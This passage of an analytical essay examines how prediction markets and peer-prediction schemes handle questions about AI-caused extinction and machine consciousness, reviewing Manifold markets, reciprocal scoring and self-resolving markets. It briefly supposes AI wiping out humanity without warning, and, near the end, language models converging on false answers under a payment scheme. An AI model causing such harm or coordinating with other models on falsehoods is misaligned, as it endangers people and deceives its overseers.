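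Users went further in expressing themselves in the other version of Manifold's *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome*, where they could submit their own answers. In a July 2025 copy, the leading answer was "We create a truth economy", at 15%, with a link to one of Krantz's own markets, followed by "Eliezer finally listens to Krantz", at 14%. Someone probably cared enough to pay for the top places, and nobody could expect to earn much by disagreeing. That is more plausible than 349 traders weighing the evidence and concluding that one user's project was the likeliest way for humanity to survive.

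People nevertheless tried to learn from the prices. A commenter on *Arguably the most important topic* sorted Yudkowsky's answers by what they implied people should do, and calculated that stories relying mostly on luck totaled 74% in the market. Some of the prices seemed to move while the commenter was writing.

### Rich accounts

One long-standing Manifold user has claimed that a few very rich accounts hold the prices of extinction markets where they want them, knowing they will probably lose mana by doing so. The user added that some of these accounts had made their fortunes on odd games about the site itself rather than by forecasting.

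This would be easy to do with limit orders, which are standing offers to trade at a set price. Someone with plenty of mana can offer to buy NO whenever the price rises above 13%, and YES whenever it falls below 12%. Other traders then can't move the price out of that range until the mana runs out. In an election market, better-informed traders could profit by accepting these offers and collecting after the vote. In an extinction market, a trader who thinks 13% is too low can never collect, and one who thinks it is too high may have to wait until the next century.

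The user gave no trading records to support the claim. *Probability of AI caused disaster* provides some suggestive evidence, having found prices of 12% to 13% for AI wiping out humanity by 2060, 2080, 2100 and 2150. Pegging could produce such similar prices, but so could traders who expect the danger to be over by 2060, as the post suggests, or who copy the price of one market into the next.

### Doom prices as evidence

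*Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak*, another LessWrong post, uses a Manifold price of 13% as a starting point for estimating the risk. The post treats the market and surveys of AI experts as the consensus, and argues that anyone who disagrees should have a short, well-supported reason. It dismisses long lists of arguments for doom and counts the remaining weak ones as a single "bit" of evidence, which it says raises 13% to 30%. (One bit doubles the odds, so the result should be 23%.)

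Critics replied that a market that can pay only one side loses the features that are supposed to make markets better than surveys, and becomes an oddly weighted poll. A commenter on *AI Doom Markets*, Kendiukhov's list of similar markets, also called them "mana-weighted polls". The most active market on that list was about how AI would kill everyone, if it did, so nobody could collect on any of the answers.

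A defender of the 13% figure answered that it was close to what expert surveys found, so the bias couldn't be very bad, and that most people were probably answering in good faith because only play money was at stake. This is reasonable, since the price would be close to zero if traders cared only about winnings. But it concedes the critics' main point. If the price is informative because people report their beliefs honestly, it works like a poll, which raises the questions of who was polled and why some answers counted for more.

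Agreement with surveys can show that Manifold's traders aren't wildly out of line with the experts, but not that either group is right, since nobody has scored either group on extinction. If traders have read the surveys, the market partly repeats them, and counting the two as independent gives the same opinion too much weight.

The agreement is also loose. Manifold's *ML researchers’ median probability of existential risk from AI* cites a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts in which the median machine-learning researcher put the chance of human extinction at about 5%. A trader commenting on Manifold cited a Metaculus forecast of 1.4% for extinction by 2100 and a range of 1% to 6% from a tournament on existential risk. Both forecasts covered extinction from every cause, yet were well below Manifold's price for extinction from AI alone.

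Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* lets traders bet directly on what experts will say. It resolves according to whether the median answer in the next expert survey is above 5%, and it stood at 69% in May 2026, with 49 traders. These traders are forecasting opinion too, but the title makes that clear, and whichever side is right can expect to collect.

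### Asking the survivors

One proposed fix is to resolve the market on expert opinion about extinction risk instead of on extinction itself. In Manifold's *If humanity survives to 2100*, the creator plans to poll experts in 2100, possibly including superintelligences, on what probability people should have given in 2023 to AI destroying humanity, or worse, before 2075. Traders who think the risk was high could then profit if humanity survives and the experts agree with them. In September 2025 the price was 38%, with 17 traders.

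A commenter on Manifold predicted enormous hindsight bias and added that if AGI always led to doom, the only people left to answer would be those in worlds that never built it. Another replied that people have estimated the risk of the Cuban Missile Crisis without much hindsight bias.

Even perfectly fair experts wouldn't remove the distortion. Suppose that in 2023 there was an even chance that the risk was 80% or 5%, depending on facts about AI that nobody yet knew. The right estimate in 2023 was 42.5%. People survive in 20% of the dangerous worlds and 95% of the safe ones, so only about 17% of surviving worlds are dangerous. If experts in 2100 have learned the facts and answer 80% or 5%, their average answer across surviving worlds is 18%. Traders collect only in those worlds, so they should price the poll at 18% rather than 42.5%. The experts could avoid this by reporting what was reasonable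 on the evidence available in 2023, but traders would have to trust them to ignore what they had learned since.

### Settling early, or twice

Human extinction would leave no one to collect a winning YES bet. Yudkowsky tried to get around this with a market on AI wiping out humanity by 2030 that is due to resolve N/A (cancelled, with stakes returned) in 2027. *Probability of AI caused disaster* describes how YES buyers can profit by selling if the price rises before then. It found this market at 13%, against 5% for an ordinary market on the same event. The difference could arise because YES buyers in the ordinary market can't collect if they are right, or because Yudkowsky's sympathisers are more likely to find his market.

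His design gives people a reason to buy YES by making resale the only way to profit. Even that profit may be temporary, because Manifold says that an N/A resolution takes back what traders made by selling. A successful trader would have had only the use of some extra mana until then.

Manifold's *If humanity avoids AI Doom until 2060* was an attempt to keep the final judgment without tying up anyone's mana. After about a week of trading, the creator resolved every answer N/A and returned all the stakes. If humanity and Manifold survive until 2060, a moderator is supposed to undo the N/A resolutions and restore the bets, and the best available experts will grade each answer from 0 to 100. The creator hoped it would work like a poll weighted by how much mana people were willing to spend.

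One trader objected that bad answers would have no consequences, whereas people in Yudkowsky's original market would at least gain or lose as prices moved with events. Returning the stakes removes the cost of waiting, but also most of the reason to be careful. The creator later called it a "weird experiment" and wasn't sure it had produced much insight.

### Smaller disasters

Proxy questions avoid the distant future by covering AI-caused disasters that leave survivors who can collect their winnings. *The curve of AI death* proposes a series of markets on different death tolls. Plagues and many other kinds of disaster follow a power law, in which the worst events are far worse than the middling ones. If AI disasters follow a similar curve, market prices for the smaller ones give some information about the risk of the most extreme.

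*Probability of AI caused disaster* found that early market prices implied a 55% chance of AI killing at least 1,000 people before 2029 and a 56% chance of it killing at least 10,000. The second probability cannot be higher than the first, because any disaster that kills at least 10,000 people also kills at least 1,000. Each market had fewer than fifteen traders, and more trading would probably fix the inconsistency.

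The definition of an AI disaster would still be unsettled. Some of the markets required the AI itself to act maliciously or recklessly. Another, which gave a 32% chance of a million deaths or $100 billion of damage before 2030, also counted people using AI to do harm. One reader asked whether the roughly $1 trillion effect on technology companies when the Chinese AI model DeepSeek went viral would qualify as damage. The post's author thought the question creators probably meant something more direct, so traders would still have to rely on a judge.

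People who expect AI to kill everyone at once have a stronger objection to proxies. Suppose there is a 10% chance of extinction and a 4% chance of a disaster that kills millions but leaves survivors. The chance of at least a million deaths is 14%, but YES holders can collect only if the survivable disaster happens. Traders who care only about winnings would ignore the futures in which nobody survives and set the price at about 4.4%, the chance of that disaster in the remaining 90%. The price would correctly reflect the survivable disasters but leave out extinction, which the proxy was meant to help measure.

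## Paying for honest forecasts when the answer cannot be checked

An organiser who can't check an answer can still compare it with other people's answers. The simplest scheme pays people for agreeing. Lehmann (2025) reviewed more than 25 schemes for rewarding honesty without knowing the truth in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, and traced this one to a computer game that von Ahn and Dabbish created in 2004. Two players saw the same picture and scored if they described it in the same words. The game was a cheap way to label large numbers of images.

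The game works well if the picture shows a lynx and both players type "lynx". But a player who recognises an Iberian lynx should still type "lynx", because the other player probably doesn't know the species. At best, paying for agreement draws out common knowledge, meaning what everyone knows and knows that the others know. If an organiser paid people for agreeing about AI consciousness, a researcher who discovered something new inside a model would earn more by giving the usual answer.

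### Predicting another team

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) developed the idea behind the nuclear-war tournament that Alexander described. Their version uses only forecasters with strong track records and pays each one for coming close to the median (middle) forecast of another group.

In one example, three forecasters win a prize only if they all give the same estimate of deaths from pandemics over the next century. They could all answer zero without doing any work, or 100 million after a quick web search, and nobody would gain by being the only one to change. But suppose everyone knows that one of them, Anna, always does the research, and anyone who does it will arrive at 500 million. The others can then win only by doing the research too. This assumes that careful people reach the same answer, which is a strong assumption for questions about machine consciousness.

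The method also gives forecasters a reason to ignore private information, as Alexander objected. Karger and colleagues propose large teams as a remedy. If each member of a 50-person team has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, there is only a 0.5% chance that they all miss it. Large teams help less with rare insights. If each member's chance is 1%, the team will miss the insight about 60% of the time.

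In June 2021 Karger and colleagues tested the method on 1,284 people recruited online, who forecast ten things that anyone could check at the end of the month, such as COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the weather. There were three groups, each with five $100 bonuses. One group competed for accuracy against the real outcomes, and another for closeness to the forecasts of 17 "superforecasters", people with exceptional records in earlier tournaments. The last group's bonuses went to people drawn at random. The table gives each group's median error on a standardised scale, where lower is better.

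| Basis for the bonus | People | Error of best guess | Error across full range of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters' answers | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Random draw | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |

People whose bonus depended on matching superforecasters did about as well on best guesses as people whose bonus depended on the truth (p = 0.40). The first group did slightly worse when the researchers counted the full range of estimates (p = 0.03), but both groups clearly beat the people who got random bonuses.

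Lehmann objects that the trial did not quite test reciprocal scoring, because the superforecasters were competing for accuracy against real outcomes. Participants may well have assumed that the panel's forecasts would be close to the truth and much better than their own. In the full scheme, the group they have to match is also just trying to match somebody. The trial is therefore good evidence that people try hard when their pay depends on matching trusted experts, but no panel has a proven record on machine consciousness.

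In a second study, Karger and colleagues had two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters predict each other's estimates of how various policies would affect American COVID-19 deaths. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. Of the 19 people who completed a survey afterwards, seven admitted they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief.

The teams' agreement doesn't show that they were right. They also forecast total deaths for 2020, with a combined median of 280,000, but the actual figure was almost 379,000. Other forecasts at the time were similar. In Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15*, Alexander said he wouldn't be too impressed even if the policy estimates matched the best published study, because the forecasters could have found that study and repeated its results.

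*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), which Philip Tetlock co-wrote, recommends reciprocal scoring for forecasts of existential risk. The method has an advantage there because forecasters who expect extinction can collect their money straight away. But the organiser would have to choose forecasters for their record on other subjects.

### A market that stops at random

In *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023) designed a market in which the last forecast stands in for the true outcome. Traders arrive one at a time, see the earlier forecasts, and report a probability once. After each report, the market closes with a small, fixed probability. The last k traders receive a flat fee, and everyone else's payment depends on whether they moved the forecast towards the final one.

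Let q₀ be the forecast that a trader finds on arrival, q the trader's own forecast, and r the final one. Using natural logarithms, the payment is

r·log(q/q₀) + (1 − r)·log((1 − q)/(1 − q₀)).

Suppose a trader moves the forecast from 0.5 to 0.7. If the final forecast is 0.8, the trader earns 0.8 × log(1.4) + 0.2 × log(0.6), or about 0.167. If it is 0.4, the trader loses about 0.172. The trader breaks even at a final forecast of about 0.60.

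Under this formula, traders do best by reporting the final forecast they expect on average. If their successors are honest and well informed, this is the same as reporting their own belief, despite the resemblance to Keynes's contest. For example, if a trader believes the probability is 0.7 and one more trader will arrive with evidence that points the right way four times in five, the new evidence has a 62% chance of raising the forecast to 0.90 and a 38% chance of lowering it to 0.37. The average final forecast is therefore 0.70.

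But traders can profit by misleading their successors. In an example from Srinivasan and colleagues, the forecast starts at 0.5, and the first trader's evidence justifies either 0.49 or 0.99. When it justifies 0.49, the trader earns almost nothing by reporting that honestly but about 0.64 by reporting 0.99. The next trader has hardly any evidence, so they believe the false report and stay close to 0.99.

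This is why the last k traders get a flat fee. Everyone whose payment depends on the final forecast then has at least k successors, whose evidence gradually reduces the effect of a lie. Srinivasan and colleagues give a formula for how many successors are enough. If each successor's evidence is right four times in five, 21 successors guarantee that even a trader who lies will expect the final forecast to be within one percentage point of their true belief. If the evidence is right only three times in five, it takes 149. Random closing matters too, because it keeps traders from knowing in advance whether they will be among the last k.

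Srinivasan and colleagues prove that, with a large enough k, honesty is an equilibrium, meaning no trader can expect to gain by lying if all the others are honest. The proof assumes that traders are rational and care only about their average winnings. They must also have a common prior, which means they start from the same probability and agree on what each possible piece of evidence would imply. Each trader must have some informative evidence, and the traders' errors must be independent.

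Traders could instead all repeat the same number. Then q equals q₀, so both logarithms and the payment are zero, except for a first trader who moves the opening forecast to that number. Repetition is still an equilibrium: if everyone else sticks to 0.5, a lone trader who reports 0.7 loses about 0.087. But traders can expect to earn more if they are all honest, whereas a scheme that simply pays for agreement gives copiers the full reward.

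### Machine consciousness and doom

The assumption of a common prior is especially doubtful for machine consciousness. Suppose a trader is convinced on philosophical grounds that no computer can be conscious, and puts the chance at 2%. The current forecast is 50%, and the trader expects later traders to reject the argument and finish at around 45%. Reporting 2% would lose about 1.08 on average, while reporting 45% would earn a little, so the market is a beauty contest for this trader, who does better by predicting later traders' forecasts than by reporting their own belief. *Carroll Mechanisms* (Brown and McCormick, 2026) considers the design for a system to help groups reason together, and concludes that it needs a common prior to be truthful.

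Traders are as unlikely as a panel of experts to make independent errors, so 149 traders may together know little more than the first ten. If nobody expects the evidence about consciousness to improve, there is also no reason to expect the last forecast to be better than the first. The design is better suited to questions that people will keep learning about but never settle, such as whether today's alignment methods would work on much more capable systems.

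Nobody can collect a payout after extinction, but this design avoids that problem because the market can close while everyone is still alive. How much this helps depends on how the danger develops. If evidence builds up over several years, for example about how quickly AI is improving or how far the leading system is ahead of its rivals, later traders will be better informed and people who saw the danger early can profit. If AI gives no warning until it is too late to stop it, the pessimists will never see the final forecast that would have rewarded them. Prices would therefore understate the risk of sudden disasters.

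Manipulation is another risk. If a market pays out at its closing price, a rich trader can push the price up, and others have no reliable way to profit by pushing it back. Closing the market at a random time and limiting each trader to one forecast make this harder. If 5% of the traders are manipulators, there is about a 5% chance that one of them makes the final forecast. The danger is greater if honest traders believe the manipulators' earlier reports, or if one person can open several accounts.

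Hossain, Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Markets*, try to make the outcome depend on evidence rather than on the last trader's opinion. Traders submit evidence as well as bets, and the market closes once it has collected a set number of items. A random draw then picks the winning answer, with better odds for the answer that more of the evidence supports. Their main example is a market on which of two language models is better at a task, where each item is a test question that a model gets right or wrong. That method suits model comparisons, but people disagree about what counts as evidence of consciousness. Whoever had to decide whether a chatbot's description of its feelings supports YES would in effect be the judge.

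### Checking now and then

Even a small chance of learning the answer can give forecasters a reason to be honest. Suppose the organiser uses a scoring rule that, on average, pays the most for honest forecasts, but can only apply it if the answer becomes known, which has a 10% chance of happening. Every forecast's expected payment is then a tenth of what it would be if the answer were certain to be known, so the honest forecast still earns the most. In Lehmann's example, forecasters predict the results of ten scientific studies and have reason to be honest about all ten if researchers might repeat any one of them. Unlike the self-resolving market, this method doesn't require anyone else to be honest. But the organiser has to offer larger prizes to make up for the low chance of paying them.

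The chance of a check also has to be the same whether the claim is true or false. Suppose a claim has a 30% chance of being true. If it is true, there is a 10% chance that someone will prove it, but if it is false, there is only a 1% chance that someone will disprove it. The claim is then proved in 3% of all cases (0.30 × 0.10) and disproved in 0.7% (0.70 × 0.01). The forecast counts only in those cases, so a forecaster who cares only about the payment should report 81% (3 / 3.7).

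Extinction is the extreme case, since a correct prediction of it never pays. For a question about consciousness, the chance of a check may be zero whichever answer is true. Mixing it with nine checkable questions won't help if forecasters can tell which one nobody will ever check.

### What people did in experiments

Experimental results are mixed. In a 2014 study by Gao and colleagues, which Lehmann describes, online workers repeatedly received a simple private signal and were asked to report it, for pay that depended on how their reports compared with other players'. They soon learned to coordinate on false reports that paid better than the truth. Workers paid a flat fee were more honest. Lehmann points out that the game was unusually easy to exploit and that honest reporting took no effort. A flat fee might do worse when people have to research a difficult question.

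Baillon, Peker and van der Zee (2025) tested effort in another experiment that Lehmann reviews. Participants had to work out which of two boxes of coloured marbles was the right one, and could see a marble from that box for each unpaid task they completed. One group bet on the real answer, one received a flat fee, and one used "peer betting", in which winnings depend on other people's answers. The peer-betting group completed more tasks than the flat-fee group but fewer than the group betting on the real answer, and extra effort made people more accurate. This is encouraging, though the marbles gave everyone clear evidence about a definite fact.

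In *Self-resolving information markets*, Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams (2018) ran an early experiment on markets that pay according to their own closing price. They suggested that traders would take the question at face value because it was the only obvious thing to coordinate on. Six people traded in small groups on the share of black balls in an imaginary urn, receiving a random draw from it every minute. Over ten rounds, the average squared error was 0.012 in the self-resolving markets and 0.033 in ordinary ones.

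Most of that difference came from one round in which the ordinary market went badly wrong. Without that round, the two averages are about 0.013 and 0.014. The researchers said their sample was too small for statistical conclusions and they hadn't tested manipulation. The instructions told traders that the closing price represented the market's judgment of the probability, which may have encouraged them to take the question at face value. One participant said it wasn't clear what else they could do.

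Lehmann also covers two experiments on self-resolving markets. In a larger urn experiment by Ahlstrom-Vij (2020), these markets were as accurate as ordinary ones, but few participants passed a test of whether they understood the rules. In a study of 78 people, Slamka and colleagues (2012) found self-resolving markets slightly less accurate than ordinary ones. Even the ordinary market in that study did no better than chance on yes-or-no questions.

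Rewarding only the top scorers can also encourage dishonest forecasts. Zhang, Pennock and Xu (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, note that the usual proofs that honesty is the best strategy assume people value every extra point equally. But if only the top five win a prize, a forecaster may prefer a risky lie to an honest answer with a higher average score. The paper proposes a scheme that avoids this problem for yes-or-no reports. Many experiments, including the reciprocal scoring trial, gave bonuses only to the best performers, so their results don't show how people would respond to the payments in the theory.

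Srinivasan and colleagues called for empirical tests of their market, but recent work has produced more designs than tests. *Collective intelligence in science* (2026) proposes a play-money market where experts share their evidence in a chat and a random draw decides the result, so a final price of 70% gives YES a 70% chance of winning. Its argument that experts would trade honestly is partly informal. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies similar payments to language models and proves that honest answers are an equilibrium. As with people, this doesn't rule out equilibria in which all the models give false answers.

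Lehmann concludes that the evidence is still too sparse and weak to recommend these schemes for use in science, policy or business. Many are also so complicated that participants don't understand what they are being rewarded for. Lehmann thinks the schemes should be judged against simply asking people what they think, which often works well. For self-resolving markets, Lehmann suggests running them on existing play-money sites as a cheap next step, where experienced traders could try to exploit them, and comparing their accuracy with chance.
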